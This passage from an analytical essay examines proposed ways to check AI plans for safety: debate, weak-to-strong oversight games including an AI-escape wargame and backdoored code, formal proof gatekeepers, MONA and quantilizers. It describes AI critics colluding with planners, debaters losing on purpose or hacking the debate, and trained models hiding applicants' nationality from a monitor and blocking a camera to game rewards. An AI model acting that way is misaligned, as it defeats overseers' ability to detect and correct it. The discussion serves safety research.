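The sturdy tree is like a scientific conclusion that rests on many studies and would survive if a few of them were wrong. A safety argument is usually more like the fragile tree, because a single false claim is enough to ruin it. The mayor's plan, for example, is safe only if none of its parts poisons anyone. Bob can give each of a million true claims a one in a million chance of being false. If those chances are independent, he implies that there is probably a flaw somewhere, and Alice can do little about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this. Their method rejects all fragile arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so it blocks many good plans along with the bad.

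Designers can strengthen a plan's safety argument by adding safeguards. If the water passes through a filter, a sensor shuts off the supply when it detects lead, and inspectors test the taps every week, people come to harm only if all three fail. A planner could look for plans like this, provided that enough of them exist and that no single hidden mistake can disable every safeguard. Such a mistake is harder to rule out for machines that burn every GPU, because the AI that designed the machines would probably have designed their safeguards too.

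The proof has other conditions. Alice must know the answer to every claim in her argument, and the judge's verdict on the last one must be correct, so people's systematic mistakes would still get through. Bob has to keep track of every combination of answers, 1,024 of them for ten claims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. The procedure that constructs him requires knowing the truth already, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

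The guarantee is also an average over many questions. An AI trained this way could be right about nearly all of them and wrong about the one plan that matters, especially since that plan would be unlike anything in its training. Three of the co-authors also found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, and the corrected proof is dated July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the wider safety argument that includes their method still "has a lot more holes to fill".

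### How often a weaker AI catches a stronger one

Researchers have tried simpler kinds of debate on language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that two 2024 studies, one by Kenton and colleagues and one by Khan and colleagues, found that a judge can become more accurate by listening to stronger AIs. Those experiments used standard question sets with known answers and models that are now several generations old. They could show that debate sometimes helps, but they compared too few models to show much about what happens as the gap between judge and debater grows.

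Engels and colleagues measured that gap with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Under such ratings, a player 400 points ahead should win ten contests out of eleven. The researchers had many models play four games against each other, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

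| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for larger gaps. Debate does best, but its 51.7 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by choosing between two debaters at random. More encouragingly, on one set of questions judges did better as they became more capable, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither side improved much.

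The result for code is less bleak than the 10 per cent figure sounds. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot than the ones weaker models wrote. In the games that were played, even the strongest attackers got past the weakest overseers only about half the time, so the 10 per cent figure seems to come from extending the measured trends to a larger gap between attacker and overseer. But the programs were short, and people would often have found the backdoors obvious.

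All the figures in the table allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to check the next. This resembles the gradual climb in amplification. The chance of winning each contest is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* is the overseer's skill at the game and *H* is its opponent's. Every contest has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the game favours overseers by 600 points when the two sides are equally capable, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill to either role. An overseer facing an AI 400 points above it keeps an advantage of 200 and wins 76 per cent of the time. With one intermediate AI halfway between them, the chain succeeds 83 per cent of the time, but with three intermediates it drops to 80 per cent, because there are more contests to lose. If the game favours neither side,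 a chain makes things worse. Direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and adding an intermediate reduces that to 6 per cent.

So short steps help only where checking is already easier than deceiving, and even the best of these chains has about an 83 per cent chance of success. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American rules require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. The best chain would meet Yudkowsky's far more lenient standard for a pivotal act, if anybody could be sure of the figures.

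The wargame comes closest to judging a plan with consequences in the world. An AI at an invented company tries to gain people's trust and escape, and a monitor tries to stop it. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions to a third AI, the narrator, which makes up what happens next and decides at the end whether the first AI escaped. The monitor never gets to read a plan and reject it. The consequences are also only as realistic as the narrator makes them, and in 12 per cent of the stories it made the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, the person the AI tries to manipulate. More capable AIs escaped about as often as less capable ones, so the results probably reflect the storytelling more than the ability to escape. None of these experiments required a judge to approve a plan that somebody would then carry out.

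*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines what sways the judge. It keeps the evidence, the claims and the order of the sentences in a debater's speech fixed, and varies only the wording that connects the facts to the conclusion. It concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. Irving and colleagues had already worried that people might believe whatever fits their existing opinions, and suggested taking a vote among several judges or training people to judge better. Neither remedy would help much with a bias that nearly everyone shares.

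AI critics can also review work without debating another AI, but the ones that reviewed Bun missed a fault, and the one in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment never approved a paper. Debate is supposed to correct both failings by giving another AI a reason to point out what the critic missed and to answer its unfair objections. This can work only if the two AIs really oppose each other.

### Critics that side with the planner

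In item 35 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people think they are playing them off against one another. In MIRI's edition he imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can examine the designer's code well enough to see that it would keep its word, both do better by cooperating with each other than by being honest with people. The designer could also hide in its design the code for a new AI that would divide the universe between them, in a form that only a superhuman checker would notice. Neither AI has to send the other a message that people could intercept.

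He adds in item 34 that people can't join such a bargain because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. An AI of human ability couldn't either, so the argument doesn't apply to the critics that companies use today. But debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger liar could say things that its critic can't refute. A critic strong enough to challenge a superhuman planner may therefore be strong enough to bargain with it. Irving and colleagues suggest matching the two sides by using the same network for both. But if the two copies want the same thing, and it isn't what people want, they could cooperate without a bargain.

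The DeepMind researchers disagreed about this item more than about most. Two of them commented on it in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. One agreed with it and found it hard to imagine sufficiently intelligent AIs playing any game that people intended. The other was unsure what the item covered but disagreed if it was meant to apply to debate, citing a reply by Christiano.

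Debate deserves separate treatment because its developers train the critic to win, whether or not it wants to help people. A critic that lets a lie pass loses the game, so training should steadily weaken any tendency to cooperate with the other side. Irving and colleagues keep the game strictly competitive for this reason. They considered rewarding both AIs when both seem honest, but the two could then earn the reward by agreeing on false statements that sound consistent.

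This kind of training discourages cooperation that shows up during training. But an AI that cares about something outside the game could play to win while losing would lead its developers to change it, and lose on purpose only in the debate over the plan that matters. If that plan gives the AIs control, nobody will be able to train the loser afterward. Irving and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which one debater hacks the computer running the debate and changes the rules so that both sides always win. The other debater could win honestly by reporting the attempt. Irving and colleagues say this makes them uneasy, because people want debaters that would never try such a thing but would catch it, and debaters that have always been honest may have had little practice at catching it.

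They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, the numbers inside the network as it works. The opponent could then easily discover a deliberate lie, though proving it to the judge would not always be easy. This would make an honest critic much more useful. But the paperclip and staple AIs need almost the same access to make their bargain, because each has to see that the other will keep its word.

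How much item 35 matters for checking plans depends on when such bargains become possible. Yudkowsky says that playing AIs against each other fails once they can reason about each other's code. That leaves a period when critics understand more than people do but can't yet make reliable promises to a planner. If critics from that period are good enough to check a plan that ends the danger, people could use them before such bargains become possible. He would answer that no such plan exists, because an AI able to produce one would already be able to bargain this way. No experiment has tested this, since the models in these games were nowhere near able to do either.

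## Can a plan be proved safe before it is carried out?

A program that only checks proofs compares each step with a fixed list of rules, so an AI planner can't bargain with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting such a program between a powerful planner and the world. The planner must submit a proof with its plan, and nobody acts on the plan until the program has accepted the proof.

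The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to what the AI does. The specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the plan meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow too many possibilities instead of too few. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the plan or on whether anyone understands the AI's internal workings.

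Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want. A panel of people who judge by intuition is at level 1.

### A tank of water

Suppose the mayor's engineers want an AI to run the pump that fills the town's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, and the fire brigade needs at least 20 to stay in it. The specification is that the level *x* must satisfy

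20 ≤ *x* ≤ 100 at every minute.

The world model describes the pump, the town and the gauge. A running pump adds between 5 and 6 cubic metres a minute, the townspeople use between 0 and 4, and the gauge may be wrong by up to 2 in either direction. After one minute,

new level = *x* + *p* − *d*,

where *p* is what the pump adds (zero if it is off) and *d* is what people use. The model doesn't predict how much water people will use. It allows any pattern within the limits, and the proof has to cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable may be impossible to build.

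The planner submits a large neural network that uses weather forecasts and electricity prices to decide each minute whether to run the pump. Nobody understands how it decides. A few lines of ordinary code overrule it, turning the pump on when the gauge reads below 40 and off when it reads 80 or more. The planner also submits a certificate, which here is a pair of numbers, 34 and 88. The planner claims that if the level starts between these numbers, it will stay between them.

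| Level now | What the pump does | Level a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to just under 38 | The gauge must read below 40, so the pump runs | 35 to 44 |
| 38 to just under 82 | Either, as the network chooses | 34 to 88 |
| 82 to 88 | The gauge must read at least 80, so the pump is off | 78 to 88 |

Every row ends between 34 and 88. If the tank starts at 60, the level is in that range after one minute, and therefore after two, and so on for as long as the model is right. These three lines of arithmetic cover every possible day in the town, but they don't explain why the network tends to pump at three in the morning.

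The engineers still have to trust the checking program, their description of the tank and pump, and their list of requirements. If the checking program has a bug, it might accept a bad certificate. If the pump actually adds 25 cubic metres a minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. And if they forgot to require something, the proof doesn't cover it. The checker is the easiest of the three to get right, because the same one works for every plan. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check formal proofs of any length.

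Certificates for real systems can be hard to find. To certify that a system will settle, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the system a number that keeps falling until the system settles, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding a suitable function can take great ingenuity, while checking one means confirming that the number always falls. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such methods, describes training neural networks to find certificates that nobody could write by hand, so that AI does the searching and the checker stays small.

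### Proofs that nobody can follow

Mathematics is the easiest place to try this, since a theorem needs no model of the world. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small program that checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reported that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs.

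One day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Lean would have rejected a proof with the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the faults, while Infobae credits outside experts.

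Human reviewers have made slow progress with the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about proofs that nobody has put into Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

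An unintelligible paper is a much smaller problem if Lean has accepted the proof. Mathematicians then have to read only the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. They have to read these carefully, because a formal statement can look just like the claim in the paper and mean something different. For example, Lean's usual subtraction for natural numbers makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians know what they wanted to prove.

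The statement also leaves out some things that people care about. OpenAI had published ten other results in August, and its staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean. One critic told Scientific American that the company's publicity had overlooked recent human work on one of the problems. A proof checker can't detect such an omission, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether it is new.

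Formally proving a result may not add much to the time needed to find it. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, or about a fifth more time, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These are the company's own figures for a single problem, though, and only 42 per cent of the October results had formal proofs. That share would probably have been higher if formal proofs always took so little extra time.

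Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. People checking an AI's plans could apply his advice more strictly and ignore any plan that came without a proof.

### Verified software and a change of direction

HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, built vehicle software partly out of components that people had proved correct, including seL4, the innermost part of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of proving a system correct has risen steeply with its size, but she expects AI to change this.

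The first application Dalrymple and colleagues list is translating a program into another language, with a proof that both versions behave the same way. Such a proof would have caught the line that disappeared from the Rust version of Bun, if it had covered the version users get as well as the developers' own.

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. A program that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can sometimes flip a digit in the next row. If the proof's model of the hardware assumes that memory keeps whatever a program stores there, the attack can work even though the proof is correct.

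Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been the main public sponsor of this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme, led by David Dalrymple, set out in 2024 to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to train AI specially for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director.

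In a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann gives another reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

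Neither reason is that the proofs failed. But the programme's aim is now closer to Christiano's hope that aligned AIs will close the security holes before a hostile AI arrives than to checking a single enormous plan.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics think mathematics rules out a reliable safety check. According to Rice's theorem, no method can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem follows from Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose somebody had a perfect safety tester. They could take any program *M* and write a new one that runs *M* in isolation and then, if *M* halts, empties the town's tank. The new program is harmful exactly if *M* halts, so testing it would reveal whether *M* halts, which contradicts Turing's proof.

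Gumbau Mezquita, in the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes from results like this that verifiably safe general AI is impossible. He argues that a general AI can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Limiting it to finite computers doesn't help, he argues, because Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no method can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. He also argues that if the AI rewrites itself, no method can tell in every case whether the next version will still be safe, and that any supervisor able to audit it would have to be a general AI too, with the same problem.

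The theorems are well established, but they rule out only what the preprint calls a universal verifier, which gives the right answer about every program. A gatekeeper can manage with less. Let *C* be the checker, *x* a program and *π* a proof. The gatekeeper needs this to hold:

if *C*(*x*, *π*) accepts, then *x* is safe.

It does not need the reverse:

if *x* is safe, then *C*(*x*, *π*) accepts for some *π*.

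No method of proof can prove every safe program safe without also proving some harmful ones safe. If one could, somebody could run a program while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually either the harm or a proof of safety would turn up. That would be a perfect test for safety, which can't exist. A trustworthy checker therefore has to reject some safe programs, much as websites reject harmless HTML. The Rust compiler likewise rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that the code handles memory safely, and the programmer then rewrites it.

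Some guarantees are possible even for a general AI. The network that runs the pump could be a general AI of any ability, and the three lines of the table would still hold, because the surrounding code overrules the network at the extremes. The proof covers the water, not the AI's goals. Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of this. He accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, and he lists "proof-carrying code", which requires a program to come with its own proof, among the restrictions that work by giving up some generality, speed or exactness. The remaining dispute is over how much people would have to give up, which Rice's theorem can't settle.

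His argument about AIs that rewrite themselves has a similar answer. A gatekeeper can refuse to run any new version without a proof that it is safe, so it doesn't have to predict whether the version will be safe. If the first version is safe and the gatekeeper works, every later version is safe too, although the AI has to wait whenever it can't find a proof. The gatekeeper doesn't have to be a general AI either, just as the program that checked the tank doesn't have to know how to run one. Keeping a clever AI from tampering with the gatekeeper is a real problem, but one of hardware and security.

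### What the specification leaves out

In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth discusses his ideal refrigerator and also gives an example from software. Someone who pays a contractor to write part of an app would like a proof that the code does what they want and has no security holes. But stating what they want in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code, if they know what they want at all, and a security expert would be suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

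This is a fair description of most apps, but some requirements are much shorter than the programs that meet them. The requirement for the tank fit on one line, and a sorting program only has to return the same items in the right order, whatever method it uses.

However, that line didn't cover water quality. The AI might keep the tank as full as the rules allow so that it can buy its electricity at night. The water would then stand for longer, the chlorine in it would decay, and bacteria could grow. The proof would still be valid, because it concerns only the level. An honest planner could cause this by accident, and an adversarial one would search for such a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that tracks harm closely in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a strong planner is working to satisfy it.

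They suggest a few remedies. A specification should set a standard that a plan can meet completely, so that the planner gains nothing by pushing further. It can also be stricter than safety requires. AI systems can criticise a specification, or find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. The mayor might then have to decide whether the same water may stand in the tank for a week, which she can do. But somebody first has to propose a rival specification that covers the age of the water.

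Ammann writes that as AI takes over the work of proving, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people have to audit these most carefully. Her programme funds research on helping them do this.

A specification for a pivotal act would be far harder to write. It can't require that nobody dies, because people die every minute anyway. It would have to require that the planner not cause deaths, which takes a formal definition of causing. Ammann mentions limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which works for a water supply because doing nothing there is fairly safe. But Yudkowsky thinks that doing nothing about AI will end with everyone dead. If the world model predicts the same, a plan that kills a billion people would meet the limit.

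### A model of the world

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world in which a plan would take effect. Yudkowsky's argument in item 29 depends on the same lack of knowledge. Better physics alone would not provide such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

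Their first reply is that a proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model goes wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a plan that somebody has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

A year has 525,600 minutes. If the model of the tank has one chance in a million of failing in any minute, the guarantee for a year is only 59 per cent. With one chance in a billion, it is 99.95 per cent. The real chances are better, because most failures of the model would not cause a flood. But the engineers still need a figure for *ε*, which they can get from the records of other pumps, whereas no such records exist for something that nobody has ever done.

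Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger to humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside the AI, but people need one they can examine. If they accept the planner's own model, a dishonest planner can leave the harm out of it, and the proof will still succeed.

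A proof about the tank can allow for everything the townspeople might do because they can't use more water than the pipes carry. Governments have more options. If an AI proposed to burn every GPU, governments might respond with nuclear war, so no plan for doing this could be proved safe unless somebody assumed that they wouldn't. The guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

Finally, they reply that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model only makes them explicit. This is right, and it is an advantage, because outsiders can challenge an assumption once it is written down. Still, other methods can discover a false assumption before it does much damage. Dalrymple and colleagues want something similar for their own systems, with a monitor that compares the model with what happens and a backup that takes over when the two differ. The tank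 could return to its old controls if the town suddenly used 10 cubic metres a minute, but after a pivotal act there may be nothing to return to.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges as evidence for the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4 per cent per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper understanding of engineering, but engineers could also learn from the many bridges that had collapsed.

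Proofs are therefore most promising where the danger lies in a machine that people can describe completely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places, stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely. These chips would not stop every other builder, because many chips without such limits already exist. But they could help to enforce a treaty, and governments would not have to trust each other if any country could check the proof. Legislators could follow every part of such a plan except the chip's design, and engineers can test a chip as well as prove things about it.

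## Can an AI be limited to plans that people can follow?

Legislators could judge a treaty about AI chips because they could follow it. Developers might try to build an AI that proposes only plans from a restricted plan class, a set of plans chosen because people can follow and judge them. For this to work, the set has to contain at least one plan strong enough to matter. The limit also can't put developers who accept it far behind those who don't.

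### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Christiano proposed a limit of this kind in 2014. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it for a few hours, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an AI approval-directed. A goal-directed AI would take whatever action best achieved its goal, even if Hugh could never understand why.

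At chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. The approval-directed Arthur may still play better than Hugh, because Hugh can recognise some good moves he would never have found. But it won't play a good move if Hugh can't see the point of it.

In return, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly, and somebody will probably notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake. Hugh also doesn't need to list forbidden options in advance, because Arthur considers what Hugh would think of each option when it comes up.

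Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe, Arthur takes the detour.

A more serious problem is that Hugh will rate some bad actions highly because he doesn't understand them. An AI that searches for the highest rating will find those actions, just as the writers in Yudkowsky's essay contest found what the judges liked. Christiano's answer is that Arthur would also choose which calculations to do by asking what Hugh would approve, and Hugh would not approve of a search for holes in his own judgement. This could work for an AI assembled from parts with known purposes. Christiano admitted that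 it would be hard if developers searched for whatever system behaved well, and modern training is closer to that.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the design would be as robust as Christiano hoped. According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, a reference site about alignment, Yudkowsky objected to the generalisations that an AI would form to predict a person. In an invented example, Arthur might learn that Hugh likes plans that reduce illness, and wrongly expect him to like a plan that reduces it by sterilising the sick.

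Christiano has illustrated the drawback of this limit with the example of a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design for one and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can build it and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done. If Yudkowsky is right about item 30, that range includes every pivotal act. Christiano hopes to shrink the range by giving Hugh help from AI assistants that improve along with Arthur, which brings back the difficulties of amplification.

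### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team that includes Shah, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval": the training optimizes only one step ahead, while an overseer considers what follows.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets credit at each step for all the rewards that follow. At step *i* it learns to choose the action that maximises the expected value of

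*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

where each *r* is a reward and *T* is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) Under MONA it learns to maximise only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much this action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program then passes all of the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so the reward for the test-writing step is 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, and the model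 learns to write easy tests. MONA counts only the correctness score for that step, so the reward is 0.9 either way.

The figures in that example are invented, but the models behaved much as it describes. After ordinary training, they wrote correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. These models scored well on their own tests and badly on a separate, thorough set. Models trained with MONA on the same rewards scored lower on their own tests and higher on the thorough set. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it tried during training.

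The second experiment used loan applications. A model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had created the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

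After ordinary training, the models scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The models had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, the model described a Welsh teacher, whom it should accept, as having a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, whom it should reject, it emphasised how little money was left each year. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these models' scores fell sharply. The change did not affect the scores of models trained with MONA, which were roughly the best possible without using nationality.

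In the third experiment, a simple simulation, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. The task ended when a camera saw a block go in, so an agent that first obstructed the camera's view could push in both blocks and score twice. The agent discovered this trick when it was trained to look far enough ahead, but not when it was trained to look only one step ahead. If the overseer's approval was unreliable, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but the researchers could still find a number of steps that let it finish without cheating.

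MONA stopped working when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed model, let it decide, and used the outcome as the approval. The tone of the summaries soon influenced that model's decisions, and nationality affected them again. Asking better forecasters for approval has a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice that the applicant's nationality is hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing about the trick.

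MONA does not protect against a single step that looks good but isn't. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises the ten tests and returns a stored answer for each. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. But a plan that arrives as one document is a single step, however many actions it describes, so people would still have to check the whole document. MONA would help more with a planner that worked in small stages and got each one approved before starting the next.

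Small steps might still add up to something powerful. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects early transformative AI to carry out impressive technological projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining those skills in large collaborations. An AI trained with MONA can also suggest steps that its overseer would never have thought of, if the overseer can see their point afterwards. But it would probably never have found move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder.

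How much a developer loses by using MONA depends on whether anyone can measure the results correctly. In Go, the score is exactly right, so ordinary training is better. In the programming experiment, ordinary training produced models that programmed worse but scored higher, and a company that compared models by those scores would have picked the worse one. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. The models they tested are now several generations old, and two of the three tasks lasted only two steps. The results therefore show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how much a developer would lose by using it in a large project.

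### Copying people

A tighter limit would allow only plans that people might have written themselves. Developers can train a model to predict what a capable person would write, then use it to predict the plans such a person would write.

Yudkowsky argues in item 32 of *AGI Ruin* that nobody can make a powerful AI purely by training it to imitate human words. He writes that words show only the surface of human thought and that no data set contains what goes on underneath. A model that learned only from the words would be weaker than the people who wrote them, unless it was powerful enough to work out how those people think. It would then contain an intelligence of its own that studies people, and it would no longer be thinking as they do.

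Christiano calls this "fairly plausible" but not at all obvious. In his 2022 reply, he put the odds at about even that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world, and he thought five years of progress in language models had raised those odds. He also pointed out that developers can choose methods in between copying each step of someone's reasoning and rewarding only the final result. But he accepts part of the worry. He thinks an AI that copies what somebody would do when trying to be nice is more likely to end up modelling whatever produces the data than to pick up a general habit of niceness.

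Developers later turned to reinforcement learning, which suggests that imitation alone was not enough to compete. This shift doesn't settle the argument about item 32, because today's models still do much of their reasoning in the words and methods they learned from people.

Imitations of people could be powerful if they were fast and numerous. Fifty scanned researchers running ten thousand times faster than normal, as in the early example of a pivotal act, would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year. Nobody would need new concepts to understand an average page of it, but there would be far too many pages for people to read, and the later ones would depend on ideas developed in earlier ones. The AI researcher Ryan Carey says in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that methods which imitate human reasoning can basically offer superhuman speed but not superhuman quality. A rival who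 also searches for ideas that people wouldn't have would keep an advantage in quality.

### Picking from the best human plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a middle course between copying people and searching for the best possible plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her method, called a quantilizer. The AI starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as those a city's engineers might write, with each plan weighted by how likely the engineers are to write it. It ranks the plans by how well it expects them to work, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random according to the same weights. If *q* is 0.01, it could draw 1,000 plans from the distribution, keep the best ten and choose one of them at random.

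An AI that always took the top plan would be easier to build but more dangerous. Its score will leave out some of what people care about, and the very highest score may belong to a strange plan that exploits the omission. The engineers might write such a plan once in a trillion attempts, but the AI would choose it every time. A quantilizer can't favour any plan that much. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted source produces plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards some plans and scales up the rest to make the probabilities add up to 1, so

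*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

If *c*(*a*) is the harm that plan *a* would do, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted source / *q*.

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Suppose one in a million of the engineers' plans would cause a catastrophe.

| Fraction of plans the AI keeps (*q*) | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe |
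|---|---|
| All of them (plain imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000,000 | None (the formula gives 1,000, and no probability can exceed 1) |

The last row is the one that matters for a pivotal act. If only one human plan in a billion would end the danger, a quantilizer that keeps the best 1 per cent will pick such a plan at most once in ten million tries. To pick one reliably, it would have to keep only the best billionth, and then there is no guarantee. In general, the risk is at most the share of trusted plans that are catastrophic divided by the share that are good enough. The guarantee meets even Yudkowsky's lenient standard only if good enough plans are more than twice as common as catastrophic ones.

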